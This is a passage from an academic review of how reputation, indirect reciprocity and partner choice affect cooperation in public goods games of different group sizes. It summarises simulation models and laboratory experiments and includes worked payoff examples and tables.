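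Newcomers have no record, so others have to guess how they will behave. If newcomers start with a good label, a free rider can exploit one group, leave and come back under a new name. But if they start with a bad one, honest newcomers may never get the chance to show that they contribute. Several of the models below start everyone with a score of zero or a good label, which is harmless as long as nobody can re-enter.

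Kamei and Putterman ran an experiment in which players chose partners for two-person public goods games over four phases of ten rounds, with their records erased between phases. Within a phase, players saw either a prospective partner's full average contribution, an average based on a random half of that partner's contributions, or nothing beyond what they remembered of their own partners. Cooperation was higher when the information was better and when full cooperation raised earnings by 70 percent instead of 30. Over the phases, players learned to stop cooperating earlier as the end of a phase approached. But with full information and the larger gain, they also learned that a good reputation pays, and cooperation grew from phase to phase even though records were erased.

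### Contributing only in good company

Players can use reputation without choosing their partners. They look at the records of the others in their group and decide whether to contribute. This is indirect reciprocity, where a contributor later gets help from people who know about the contribution but did not necessarily benefit from it.

Shinsuke Suzuki and Eizo Akiyama built the best-known model of this kind for groups in 2005, and Vilone and colleagues rebuilt it to test it. The population has 200 players, each with a public image score between −5 and 5. Each player also has a threshold between −5 and 6 and contributes if the average score of the other group members is at least that high, so a player with a threshold of −5 always contributes and one with a threshold of 6 never does. After 800 games, each played by a randomly drawn group, players with higher earnings leave more offspring,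 who inherit the threshold but start with a score of zero. The multiplier is 0.85 times the group size, so each contributed token returns 0.85 tokens to every member, however large the group.

Cooperation evolves in groups of four. It becomes less frequent as groups grow, with contributors and free riders coexisting at intermediate sizes, and doesn't survive in large groups. Vilone and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the strength of selection and the range of the scores. When they fixed the multiplier at 3, cooperation declined much more sharply with group size. This would be expected from the incentives, because with a fixed multiplier a contributor needs more additional contributors to break even as the group grows, while with a multiplier of 0.85*n* the number needed stays at 0.18.

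The incentives can't explain why cooperation declines at 0.85*n*, since the assortment that contributors need falls as such groups grow. Suzuki and Akiyama attribute the decline to the difficulty of observing many people's reputations, but cooperation also declined in the replication, where players were given the scores of everyone in their group. Averaging the scores is probably part of the reason, because one free rider lowers the average less in a larger group. If one member is a free rider with a score of −5 and all the others have 5, a contributor sees an average of 1.7 among the other members in a group of four and 4.5 in a group of 20. A contributor with a threshold of 2 would refuse to contribute in the small group but would contribute in the large one even with five free riders present. To refuse when there is a single free rider among 20 players, a contributor needs a threshold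 close to 5, which would also lead them to refuse over another contributor's occasional slip.

Contributors who respond to a free rider by holding back hurt one another, and the damage grows with group size. At an MPCR of 0.4, with one free rider in the group, a contributor who keeps back 20 tokens reduces the other contributors' combined earnings by 16 tokens in a group of four and 144 in a group of 20. Under image scoring, holding back also worsens that contributor's record, which gives their next group a reason to hold back.

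In *Three-person game facilitates indirect reciprocity under image scoring*, Suzuki and Akiyama studied strict discriminators, who contribute only when everyone else in the group has a good label. Suppose everyone in a population is a strict discriminator and starts with a good label, and 1% of intended contributions fail. The share contributing in each round is then 0.99 times the chance that all *n* − 1 other group members contributed in the previous round.

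| Round | Pairs | Groups of 4 | Groups of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 2 | 98% | 96% | 82% |
| 3 | 97% | 88% | 2% |
| 4 | 96% | 67% | 0% |
| 5 | 95% | 30% | 0% |
| 6 | 94% | 3% | 0% |

Each mistake leads to one retaliation at a time when people interact in pairs, but in a group of 20 it spoils the round for 19 other people, who all start the next round with a bad reputation.

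In three-person games, retaliation on this scale also stops unconditional contributors from taking over. In two-person games, unconditional contributors keep their good labels and earn more than discriminators, who punish each other. Unconditional contributors therefore spread, and free riders then exploit them. In three-person games, an unconditional contributor usually shares a group with two discriminators and suffers when one of them retaliates against the other. Suzuki and Akiyama found that strict discriminators can therefore be stable in groups of three, although they never are in pairs. But they also found that contributions die out in a population of only discriminators. High cooperation lasted only where discriminators lived alongside unconditional contributors, who kept enough good labels in the population while the discriminators kept free riders out.

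*Evolutionary phenomena of indirect reciprocity in n-person games*, a set of slides by Suzuki and Akiyama, extends the stability result to groups of 20 and 50. This is weak evidence that image scoring supports cooperation in large groups, because a population can be stable while contributing almost nothing. With four players and a steady supply of mutants, their populations cycled. Strict discriminators replaced free riders, more generous players replaced the strict ones, and free riders then returned.

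Duca and Nax tested image scoring with 192 people, who made 11,520 decisions in groups of four. The computer reshuffled the groups every round, and for the first 20 rounds players knew nothing about their new groupmates. In later phases of 20 rounds they saw individual scores, group scores, or ratings that players gave one another. Each score covered only the previous round. Contributions began at only slightly different levels and declined at about the same speed under every system, including the one without scores. Players contributed more when more of their groupmates had good scores, but at less than 80 percent of the rate that would have kept the number of good scores from falling.

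Reputation can raise contributions in groups under other conditions. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, had groups of five play a video game in which apples grow in an orchard only if somebody leaves it to clean a polluted river. Groups succeeded when players could identify one another and follow each other's contributions over time, and failed when players were anonymous. Artificial agents that learned by trial and error behaved the same way once the researchers gave them an incentive to keep a good reputation, mainly a penalty for contributing less than their peers. This differs from the Suzuki and Akiyama model because a player who dislikes looking worse than the others may clean the river even if nobody retaliates. Players in the Duca and Nax experiment had less reason to care how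 they looked, because they were about to be reshuffled and a bad score lasted one round.

### A reputation for punishing

Dos Santos and Wedekind asked whether a record of who had punished free riders would work better in large groups than a record of who had contributed. In their simulations, 500 players played an average of five public goods games each in randomly formed groups. After each game, members could pay to fine everyone who had free ridden. In one version of the model, players knew who had contributed in their last game, and in the other they knew who had punished. A player's strategy set how many groupmates with a given reputation the player needed before contributing, and whether the player punished. Everyone started as a free rider who never punished, and the simulations ran for 20,000 generations. The multiplier rose with group size to keep the incentive similar.

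Cooperation became rarer in larger groups, whether reputations were for contributing or for punishing. It was more common at any given group size when reputations were for punishing, and it persisted at higher rates of forgetting. It seldom got started when reputations were for contributing.

A player who knows that one groupmate punishes free riders can do better by contributing. If the punisher would fine a free rider β, contributing gains the player β − *c*(1 − *r*/*n*), the fine avoided minus the usual private loss. In the four-player game where contributing 20 tokens brings a private loss of 12, a fine of 15 makes contributing worth 3 tokens more than free riding. Knowing that one groupmate contributes does not change the loss of 12, so the player still does better by free riding.

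Players also don't need to remember everybody, because recognising one punisher is enough. If a group of 20 has three punishers and players have a 20 percent chance of forgetting each reputation, a player remembers all 19 companions only about 1 percent of the time, but remembers at least one punisher 99 percent of the time.

Punishers' reputations don't make cooperation permanent. In some runs, players who contributed and punished unconditionally replaced those who looked at reputations. Contributors who avoided the cost of punishing then replaced the unconditional punishers, and free riders followed. The model also leaves out partner choice, which dos Santos and Wedekind expect would raise cooperation further. However, people choosing partners may not look for punishers. Dos Santos and Wedekind cite a 2011 experiment by Bettina Rockenbach and Manfred Milinski, in which about half of the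 participants avoided low contributors when choosing whom to play with and ignored who had punished. Punishers almost never hid that they had punished.

### Judging a whole group

A player in a group of ten may see seven of the others labelled good and two labelled bad, and must decide whether to contribute. In the 2023 model by Wei and colleagues, players consider a group good if the share of members they regard as good reaches a threshold, λ. A low λ makes players lenient, while at λ = 1 a single bad member is enough for them to consider the group bad. The model combines this threshold with each of the leading eight rules. To study how players label one another, Wei and colleagues fixed the strategies in a population of 60 that played in groups of ten. A third of the players followed one of the eight rules, a third always contributed and a third always free-rode.

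Lenient thresholds made free riders easy to identify, because everyone else contributed. Strict thresholds led players to regard most groups as bad, and the rules allow players to withhold from a bad group. Free riders always withhold, so they looked like players who withhold only from bad groups. With a strict threshold of λ = 0.9, players following four of the eight rules labelled more than 70 percent of free riders good. Four of the rules also treat contributing to a bad group as bad, and players who followed them came to distrust unconditional contributors.

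When strategies could evolve, all eight rules sustained cooperation over some range of λ, and a moderate threshold did best. Lower payoffs favoured stricter thresholds.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, modelled players with public labels, mostly in groups of three. They examined every combination of a rule for judging players and a rule for acting, and looked for cooperative combinations that no rare alternative strategy could invade. With error rates of 2 percent, 656 combinations passed at a multiplier of 2, 250 at 1.5 and 128 at 1.1. Those 128 were also the ones that kept payoffs above 90 percent of the maximum. In all of them, players contribute when all the others are good, and a good player who finds exactly one bad member in the group withholds and is still labelled good. Wei and colleagues sum this up as "all good, help; one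 bad, halt". How players treat groups with several bad members hardly matters, because such groups seldom occur once cooperation is established. This principle also held in groups of four.

The two results probably differ because of disagreement among observers. With private opinions and groups of ten, observers often can't agree on whether a group deserved a contribution, and a strict rule makes such disagreements more common. In the 2026 model everybody shares the same labels, so observers always agree on whether a player was right to withhold. Dos Santos and Wedekind doubted that rules of this kind could work in large groups, since an observer has to know the labels of all the player's companions. Even with perfect agreement, a strict rule does more harm as groups grow, because players are more likely to have a companion with a bad label. If 2 percent of players have a bad label, a randomly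 drawn player has at least one such companion 4 percent of the time in a group of three, 32 percent in a group of 20 and 55 percent in a group of 40.

Under 12 of the 128 combinations, a population can also get stuck with bad labels. It recovers from mistakes if enough players have good labels, but if too few do, almost everyone ends up with a bad label and keeps it. This happens because a player with a bad label can regain a good one only when playing with good players, or not at all. In games between pairs, the share of good labels always returns to the same level, wherever it starts. Wei and colleagues found that populations get stuck this way only when false accusations are much more common than undeserved good labels. Undeserved good labels therefore help a population that has already collapsed, although they help free riders in one that hasn't.

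The study also tested how two language models from 2025, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge players in the three-person game. Given only the rules and the labels, both approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding in almost every situation, which amounts to image scoring. When the prompt explained what successful rules have in common, or asked for a norm that resists free-riding, they more often accepted withholding from groups with two bad members, but accepted withholding from groups with one bad member in only a minority of answers. According to the study's model, a population that relied on such judgements would be vulnerable to free riders.

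### Grouping players by their labels

Under all the rules so far, a mistaken label can lead contributors to withhold their contributions. Groups can also use labels to choose their members. In the model by Vilone and colleagues, cooperation becomes dominant even in groups of 20 when groups pick some members by image score.

A hypothetical example shows how accurate labels have to be for this purpose. Each player in a large population is either a contributor or a free rider, and carries a label that is correct with probability *q*. Players with good labels form groups with each other at random, and so do players with bad labels. Suppose that half the population contributes. A share *q* of the players with good labels are then contributors, compared with 1 − *q* of those with bad labels. A contributor has a good label with probability *q* and a bad one otherwise, so the chance that a companion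 contributes is *q*² + (1 − *q*)². For a free rider it is 2*q*(1 − *q*). The difference between them is the assortment:

$$a = (2q-1)^2$$

Labels that are right half the time produce no assortment, labels that are right 90 percent of the time produce an assortment of 0.64, and perfect labels separate contributors from free riders completely. Setting *a* equal to the assortment that contributors need gives the accuracy above which they do better than free riders.

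| Group size | Accuracy needed if *r* = 3 | Accuracy needed if MPCR = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| 40 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.56 |

With a fixed multiplier of 3, labels never need an accuracy above 0.79, at any group size. With a fixed return per head, labels only slightly more accurate than a coin toss are enough in a group of 100.

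Labels this inaccurate would be useless to strict discriminators. If everyone in a population contributed and each label were right 77 percent of the time, a strict discriminator in a group of 20 would see good labels on all 19 other members in fewer than one group in a hundred, and would withhold in the rest. In the example, a mislabelled contributor has worse companions for a while, but nobody stops contributing because of it, so the errors don't spread and a larger group doesn't compound them.

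They do matter more when one type is rare. If *x* is the share of contributors and *g* = *qx* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *x*) is the share of players with good labels, the assortment is

$$a = (2q-1)^2\,\frac{x(1-x)}{g(1-g)}$$

If 990 of 1,000 players contribute and labels are right 90 percent of the time, 99 contributors and nine free riders have bad labels. When a free rider is grouped with them, 92 percent of the others still contribute, so the bad label barely lowers the free rider's payoff. The assortment drops to about 0.07, below the 0.11 that contributors need in groups of four with a multiplier of 3, and free riders become more common again.

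Free riders don't take over, because the labels work better when free riders are more common. With the same accuracy and multiplier, the population settles at about 98 percent contributors in groups of four, 94 percent in groups of 20 and 92 percent in very large groups. The formula is symmetrical, so contributors also do worse than free riders when contributors are very rare, since most of the good labels then belong to free riders. Contributors can't spread from below about 2 percent of the population in groups of four, or 6 percent in groups of 20.

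The example leaves out players who manipulate their labels. Suppose the labels are perfect but reflect only the last round, and almost everyone else always contributes or always free rides. A player could then contribute among the free riders to earn a good label, free ride among the contributors in the next round, and repeat. Over the two rounds this player gains *rc*/*n* − *c* among the free riders and (*n* − 1)*rc*/*n* among the contributors, a total of *c*(*r* − 1). A steady contributor gains that much in every round, so alternating earns half as much as always contributing, whatever the group size.

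A free rider who can return under a new name, with a good label each time, never has to play among the other free riders and earns *c*(1 − *r*/*n*) more per round than a steady contributor. If contributions are 20 tokens and the multiplier is 3, the advantage is 5 tokens in a group of four and 17 in a group of 20.

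## Choosing group members by reputation

When players with good labels form groups with one another, everybody still plays the same number of games. If groups instead pick their members individually, players with good records get better partners and are also invited to play more often.

### What an invitation is worth

A free rider gains from an invitation to any group that has a contributor, but a contributor gains only if enough other members contribute. In the four-player game with a multiplier of 1.6, a contributor ends above the endowment only if at least two of the three companions contribute. More invitations to groups with few contributors therefore reduce contributors' earnings, while free riders still gain.

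In general, contributors profit from a game if the share of their companions who contribute exceeds (*n* − *r*)/(*r*(*n* − 1)). This is also the assortment that contributors need, because a free rider with no contributing companions gains nothing, so any contributor who profits does better than that free rider.

Once contributors mostly play with one another, the number of games each player joins also affects who earns more. Suppose a free rider has entered a population of contributors, so that everyone's companions contribute. In each game a contributor gains *c*(*r* − 1) and the free rider gains the larger amount *c*(*r* − *r*/*n*). Contributors still earn more in total if they play more than (*r* − *r*/*n*)/(*r* − 1) times as many games as the free rider. The table shows this ratio for two fixed multipliers and for a fixed MPCR.

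| Group size | *r* = 1.6 | *r* = 3 | MPCR = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.13 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 2.40 | 1.35 | 1.20 |
| 20 | 2.53 | 1.43 | 1.09 |
| 40 | 2.60 | 1.46 | 1.04 |

To earn as much as free riders, contributors must be invited to more games. If the multiplier *r* is fixed, the ratio of games they need grows with group size but never exceeds *r*/(*r* − 1). If the marginal per capita return (MPCR) is fixed, contributors in large groups need hardly more games than free riders.

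### Drawing neighbours by their record

*Partner selections in public goods games with constant group size* models 500 players on a scale-free network, where most players have few neighbours and a few hubs have many. Each player joins by linking to four existing players, so everyone has at least four neighbours and the average is about eight. Half the players start as contributors.

In every round, each player organises one game and draws a fixed number of neighbours, *g*, to play in it, so the group size *n* is *g* + 1. A neighbour's chance of being drawn is proportional to the number of past rounds in which they contributed. Each player then compares their total earnings, from their own game and the games they were drawn into, with those of a random neighbour. If the neighbour earned more, the player copies the neighbour's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference.

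Suppose an organiser has eight neighbours. Four are steady contributors who have contributed in 100 rounds, and the other four have contributed in 25. If the organiser draws one partner with probability proportional to past contributions, that partner is a steady contributor 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if every neighbour is equally likely to be drawn. If the organiser draws four partners this way, an average of 74 percent are steady contributors. An organiser who needs all eight neighbours has no choice, so the share is 50 percent.

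Drawing group members by reputation record led to much more cooperation than drawing them at random. Players with poor records received fewer invitations and had fewer chances to exploit others, while contributors received more invitations and improved their records further. When most of the population contributed, some hubs switched back and forth between contributing and free-riding under random draws, but hubs kept contributing under draws by record.

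Larger groups needed a lower *r*/*n* to reach the same level of cooperation. But *r*/*n* is the MPCR, so the multiplier *r* can still be higher in a larger group. With random draws, larger groups also cooperated more when the MPCR was below 0.87, which corresponds to a multiplier of 1.74 in pairs and 4.35 in groups of five.

The paper explains the pattern with a simpler network, in which everyone has *k* neighbours and organisers draw at random. Because players copy their neighbours, a contributor has on average Δ*k* more contributing neighbours than a free rider does. Contributors then earn more if

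$$\frac{r}{n}\left[1 + (n-1)\frac{\Delta k}{k}\right] > 1$$

This is the assortment condition with Δ*k*/*k* in place of *a*. At any fixed assortment below 1, larger groups need a lower MPCR but a higher multiplier.

However, the simpler calculation leaves out invitations. In this model each organiser fills *g* places, so the average player takes part in *n* games per round. A free rider whom all the neighbours avoid plays only in the game they organise. If everyone else in that game contributes, contributors earn more than the free rider when *r* exceeds *n*²/(*n*² − *n* + 1). The table compares this case with one in which contributors and free riders play the same number of games, but contributors have one more contributing neighbour out of four.

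| Group size | Better companions only: MPCR needed | *r* needed | Complete avoidance: MPCR needed | *r* needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 0.43 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 2.29 | 0.31 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 0.24 | 1.19 |

The required MPCR falls with group size in both cases, as it did in the simulations, but the required multiplier rises in one case and falls in the other. Groups of five need a lower multiplier than pairs only if their required MPCR is less than 40 percent of that for pairs. Complete avoidance is also impossible for many players in groups of five, because about a third of players in a network built this way have exactly four neighbours and have to invite them all.

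In an earlier model by Santos, Santos and Pacheco, everyone had to play with all their neighbours, and larger groups harmed cooperation. Groups in that model can grow only if players have more neighbours, whereas in the 2009 model the network stays the same. In *When selection pays*, Szolnoki (2024) calculated the multiplier above which contributors win when players form groups with only some of their neighbours. He found that this restriction helps contributors, which fits the first case in the table, where smaller groups need a lower multiplier.

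Reputation in the 2009 model is a running total in which old rounds count as much as recent ones. The paper presents this as an advantage, since a single lapse does little harm to a reliable contributor. But someone who contributed for 1,000 rounds and then free rode for 100 is still drawn 91 percent as often as a neighbour who contributed throughout.

### Filling part of a group by record

Vilone and colleagues used the image scores of Suzuki and Akiyama but let groups choose some of their members. Fixed members fill three quarters of each group, and every player is a fixed member of exactly one group. With 150 players and groups of 20, there are ten groups of 15 fixed members, and each needs five more. Each group considers random outsiders and accepts those with a positive score. It accepts someone without a positive score only if nobody in the population has one. Each generation plays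 ten rounds this way.

Full cooperation evolved in about ten generations, in groups of 4 and of 20. When groups filled the open places at random, there was less cooperation than in the original model, where every group was a random draw from the whole population. In the original model, the usual winners in a fully cooperative population were players who contribute if the others' average score is at least zero. With choice, more generous players also survived, at every threshold below zero, probably because groups had already kept out the people a stricter threshold would have protected them from.

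The multiplier in these simulations was 0.85 times the group size, or 3.4 in groups of 4 and 17 in groups of 20. Contributors need an assortment of 0.06 in groups of 4 and less than 0.01 in groups of 20. With a fixed multiplier of 3, they would need 0.30 in groups of 20. Vilone and colleagues tested the fixed multiplier only without partner choice, so their result doesn't show that choice can sustain cooperation in large groups when the return per head shrinks with group size.

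A simplified version of their model shows roughly what would happen. In it, half of the players always contribute 20 tokens, the other half never contribute, and groups recognise contributors perfectly. Contributors therefore receive all the invitations, two for every three contributors in each round. Free riders play only in their fixed group, where they avoid the private loss from contributing. The table compares that loss with contributors' average earnings from invitations.

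| Group size | Private loss if *r* = 3 | Earned from invitations if *r* = 3 | Private loss if *r* = 0.85*n* | Earned from invitations if *r* = 0.85*n* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 5 | 11.7 | 3 | 15 |
| 12 | 15 | 11.7 | 3 | 71.7 |
| 20 | 17 | 11.7 | 3 | 128.3 |

With a fixed multiplier of 3, invitations are worth the same at any group size, but the net loss from contributing grows with group size. Free riders therefore earn more than contributors in groups of 12 and 20. Contributors can earn more in groups of up to eight, provided that most of the population already contributes.

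In this example, contributors in groups of 20 need a multiplier of only about 3.6, far below 17, and a multiplier of 4 is enough in groups of any size. The limit is 4 because groups choose a quarter of their members. In very large groups, the multiplier has to exceed one divided by the share of members that groups choose, so groups that choose half of their members need a multiplier of only 2.

Giardini and Vilone (2016), in *Evolution of gossip-based indirect reciprocity on a bipartite network*, replaced the public scores with private opinions. Players form opinions of the people they have played with and pass them on in conversations. A listener averages the speaker's opinion with their own. A group admits an outsider if its members' opinions of that person are not negative on average, so groups admit complete strangers.

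The number of places open to choice mattered more in this model. In groups of four, cooperation fell with each additional permanent place and disappeared when all four were permanent. Without gossip, cooperation also died out at every group size. Groups of four needed at least five phases of playing and gossiping per generation for contributors to win, but two were enough in groups of 20. Giardini and Vilone again set the multiplier at 0.85*n*, which favours large groups. Members of a group of 20 also learn more from each game because they observe 19 people instead of three.

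They also distinguished between two kinds of mistake in gossip. When listeners sometimes took good reports for bad ones, groups turned away some contributors, but contributors still won in groups of 20. In groups of four, contributors survived until listeners mistook nearly half of the good reports for bad ones. Cooperation suffered more when listeners took bad reports for good ones and groups admitted free riders. A group that wrongly refuses a contributor can usually find another, while a free rider who gets in takes a share of the pot and earns more than the contributors there. Gossip in these simulations was never malicious, and free riders passed on what they knew as accurately as anyone else. When players listened only to people they thought well of, cooperation fell faster as the number of open places shrank.

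### Why the pool has to be larger than the group

Roberts (2015), in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, found that cooperation increased with group size. However, players in his model meet in pairs, and one of them can pay 1 unit to give the other 2. "Group size" here is the number of people among whom a donor can look for a recipient.

Each player's reputation depends only on their last decision. A donor considers random members of the pool until they find one with a good reputation. If they have found no one after considering about as many people as there are in the pool, they must decide whether to help the last one. In 10,000 generations of 10,000 players, 96 percent of decisions were cooperative with a pool of 100, 95 percent with a pool of 10 and 71 percent with a pool of 4. When donors could not choose whom to help, 52 percent of decisions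 were cooperative with a pool of 100.

Partner choice works so well here because a donor who meets a free rider can look for a better recipient instead of refusing to help and hurting their own reputation. A rule that excused players for refusing to help free riders raised cooperation to 85 percent when players could not choose partners, but made almost no difference when they could.

Cooperation is lower in a pool of four because donors often have nobody with a good reputation to choose. If a fifth of players have good reputations, the chance that a donor has none to choose from is 51 percent with three other people in the pool, 13 percent with nine and practically zero with 99.

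A donor has to find only one person with a good reputation, but the organiser of a public goods game has to find *n* − 1. The following table assumes an organiser who has 100 candidates, recognises the contributors and invites them before any free riders.

| Group size | Companions who contribute, if 50 of 100 candidates do | Companions who contribute, if 20 of 100 candidates do |
| --- | --- | --- |
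| 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% |
| 40 | 100% | 51% |
| 80 | 63% | 25% |
| 101 | 50% | 20% |

A group that is small relative to the pool can exclude free riders even if they make up most of the candidates. Once the group needs more members than there are contributors, each additional member brings its composition closer to the pool's, and contributors lose their advantage in being invited. With 50 contributors and 50 free riders among the candidates, an organiser of a group of 20 invites no free riders, but an organiser of a group of 80 has to invite 29.

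Roberts' result is consistent with the idea that cooperation is harder in large groups. Organisers have more choice when the pool of candidates grows, but less when they must fill a larger group from the same pool. If the pool grows in proportion to the group, they have as much choice as before but must check more candidates.

Checking candidates may have drawbacks. In another version of his model, Roberts let choosiness evolve, and donors who rejected somebody risked not finding anyone else. When rejection carried no risk, about half of the players were choosy and 88 percent of decisions were cooperative. When each rejection halved a donor's chance of playing, 43 percent were choosy and 80 percent of decisions were cooperative. Even when each rejection cut the chance by nine tenths, cooperation was 72 percent.

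Rejecting candidates would be a much more serious problem for an organiser who has several places to fill. Suppose that half of a large pool have good records, that each rejection halves the chance that the game takes place, and that the organiser rejects everyone with a bad record. A pair would then play two thirds of the time, a group of four 30 percent of the time, and a group of 20 about once in 2,200 attempts. If 95 percent of the pool had good records, 61 percent of groups of 20 would play. Large groups can therefore be selective once most people contribute, but this would be very difficult while contributors are uncommon.

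### One-sided and mutual choice

In the studies described so far, organisers and donors pick people who cannot refuse, even when the organiser is a free rider who has gathered a group of contributors. Mutual choice would protect contributors from this, so one might expect it to increase cooperation.

*Partner Selection in Public Goods Experiments* (Coricelli, Fehr and Fellner, 2004) reports an experiment in which participants played two-person public goods games in six sequences of five rounds, keeping the same partner within each sequence. Between sequences, they could pay to choose a new partner from a pool of six. Cooperation was significantly higher when choice was one-sided than when both sides had to agree or when the researchers rematched the pairs at random. Participants spent a substantial amount on choosing partners throughout the experiment.

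A likely reason is that mutual choices often fail. If three of the six players are contributors and three are free riders, everybody wants a contributor as a partner, so the free riders will mostly pick people who don't want them. Even the contributors may not pick each other. If each player names one of the other five at random, an average of only 0.6 pairs match, out of a possible three. A player who has earned a good record may therefore still end up with a random partner, which weakens the reason for earning it. Under one-sided choice, a chooser who has paid always gets the partner they want.

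Mutual choice can work when partners can stay together as long as they like. In *Choosing a Cellmate in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, participants formed voluntary partnerships in a repeated two-person game and could talk in a chat room. Mutual choice raised cooperation, and lasting relationships replaced random encounters. Matching may matter less here because two players who have found each other don't need to search again.

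Agreement becomes harder to reach as groups grow, because a group of four contains six pairs and a group of 20 contains 190. If any two people accept each other with a probability of 95 percent, independently of other pairs, everyone in a group of four accepts everyone else 74 percent of the time. In a group of 20, that happens about once in 17,000 attempts. If only the organiser and each member have to accept each other, a group of 20 forms 38 percent of the time.

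Wang, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Reputation-based mutual selection rule promotes cooperation in spatial threshold public goods games*, modelled this weaker form of agreement. Their 900 players sit on a square lattice with eight neighbours each, and every player organises a game. A neighbour joins if the two players' reputations, which run from 0 to 1, differ by no more than a tolerance, *h*. The game goes ahead only if enough players take part. The multiplier is fixed.

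A moderate tolerance of about 0.4 was best for cooperation. With a high tolerance, everyone accepts everyone, and free riders win unless the multiplier is large. With a tolerance of 0.2, contributors reject one another because of how the model computes reputation. A player's score for each round is the share of nine possible games they contributed to, so a contributor who took part in all nine gets 1, one who took part in three gets 0.33, and a free rider gets 0. The player's new reputation is the average of this score and their previous reputation. Contributors who are turned away play fewer games, so their reputations fall toward those of free riders, which leads to more rejections. Free riders avoid this problem because their reputations are all similarly low.

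Cooperation also declined as the required number of participants rose from three to nine. When a game needs all nine people, a single rejection cancels it, and the contributors lose reputation through no fault of their own. At a multiplier of 2.5, almost nobody contributed at any tolerance level, so mutual choice could not make up for that low a return.

The group's consent to admit a candidate can also matter more than the candidate's consent to join. Nakamaru and Yokoyama (2014), in *The Effect of Ostracism and Optional Participation on the Evolution of Cooperation*, put 100 players into random sets of about five candidates and let them decide by image score who would play. When candidates could only choose whether to join, based on the other candidates' scores, cooperation never evolved. Free riders gain from joining any group with a contributor in it, and nothing kept them out. When the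 group could turn candidates away, cooperation evolved. Under the rules that worked best, also letting candidates choose whether to join made little further difference.

The multiplier in these simulations was always between 1 and 2, so this model shows how selection by reputation works when a larger group means a lower return per head. Smaller sets of candidates were better for cooperation, but with more than 20 candidates, cooperation seemed to rise again as the set grew. Nakamaru and Yokoyama warn against concluding that large groups help, because the groups that played were smaller than the sets of candidates and more people sat out.

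### Choosing the successful

Organisers who cannot see past contributions may choose partners by their success. Brede (2012, *Preferential opponent selection in public goods games*) reports that a preference for successful co-players strongly increases cooperation, both on grids and on networks where some players have many more neighbours than others. Such a preference can also spread in a population that starts without one. However, free riders earn the most within any one group, so success indicates a contributor only if contributors mostly play with each other.

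In *Payoff-Driven Coevolution and Oscillatory Dynamics in Hypergraph* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a player's earnings determine how many groups they can belong to. Players join groups with high payoffs and leave those with low payoffs. If a group has had no contributors for a long time, a new group replaces it, with members drawn in proportion to their earnings. Free riders in good groups therefore get additional places, which they would have been denied if members were chosen by their record of contributions.

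Cooperation survived in this model only if players responded to their earnings at a moderate rate. If they expanded too quickly, free riders reached the clusters of contributors and broke them up. If they expanded too slowly, contributors could not build enough groups to spread. In some simulations the population went through cycles of growth and collapse. Group size may be part of the reason. The simulations start with groups of three and a multiplier of at least 3, so free-riding brings no advantage at first. But groups with high earnings attract new members while the multiplier stays the same, and free-riding becomes profitable once the number of members exceeds the multiplier.

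Other recent models use reputation without letting it decide who joins a group. In *Reputation assimilation mechanism for sustaining cooperation* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), players sit on a lattice and always play with all their neighbours. A group with a reputable organiser gets a higher multiplier, and players are more likely to copy neighbours with good reputations. Cooperation becomes easier to sustain, but free riders remain in every group around them, however bad their reputations.

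## Sorting players into groups by how much they gave

Choosing group members by reputation requires records of what people did in earlier games, but an organiser who can see everyone's current contributions can sort players without such records. The organiser collects all the contributions, ranks the players, and puts the highest contributors in one group, the next highest in a second, and so on. Gunnthorsdottir, Vragov and colleagues (2010), in *Near-efficient equilibria in contribution-based competitive grouping*, worked out how players who care only about money would respond to this rule. In the better of two possible outcomes, most of them contribute everything and a few contribute nothing.

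Each group's pot still pays out by the usual formula, so if the groups were already fixed, any player would earn more by keeping their tokens. But the groups form after the players have decided, and a player's contribution determines which group they join. The organiser breaks ties at random. Only contributions in the current round count, so players can't benefit from an old reputation and newcomers don't need one.

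### Why most players contribute and a few don't

Suppose 12 players with 20 tokens each are sorted by contribution into three groups of four, with an MPCR of 0.4. Full contribution by everyone isn't stable, because a single free rider would rank last but still share a group with three contributors. The free rider would earn 44 tokens instead of 32, the same gain as in the ordinary game.

The table shows average earnings for each number of free riders, assuming that players give either everything or nothing.

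| Free riders among 12 players | Contributors earn on average | Free riders earn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 32 | – |
| 1 | 29.8 | 44 |
| 2 | 28.8 | 36 |
| 3 | 29.3 | 28 |
| 4 | 32 | 20 |

A contributor considering switching has to compare their current earnings with what free riders earn in the next row, because switching adds a free rider. With one free rider, a contributor earns 29.8 on average and would earn 36 by switching. With two, a contributor has an 80 percent chance of being in an all-contributor group, which pays 32, and a 20 percent chance of being in the last group, which pays 16. This averages 28.8, and switching would bring only 28. The two free riders don't want to switch either, since each would fall from 36 to an average of 29.8. Ten contributors and two free riders are therefore a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice.

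No player gains by making a partial contribution in this situation. A contributor who gives 19 tokens instead of 20 ranks below all the other contributors, is certain to be placed in the last group and earns 16.6 tokens. A free rider who gives one token stays in the last group and loses 0.6 tokens.

Gunnthorsdottir and colleagues show that any equilibrium with positive contributions must have this form. If the contributors all gave the same amount but kept something back, one of them could give slightly more and be sure of avoiding the last group, so they must all give their full endowment. The contributors also can't fill their groups exactly, because they give everything only when some of them will have to share a group with free riders. With eight contributors and four free riders, for example, one of the eight could give a single token, still rank eighth and earn 43.4.

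### The number of free riders

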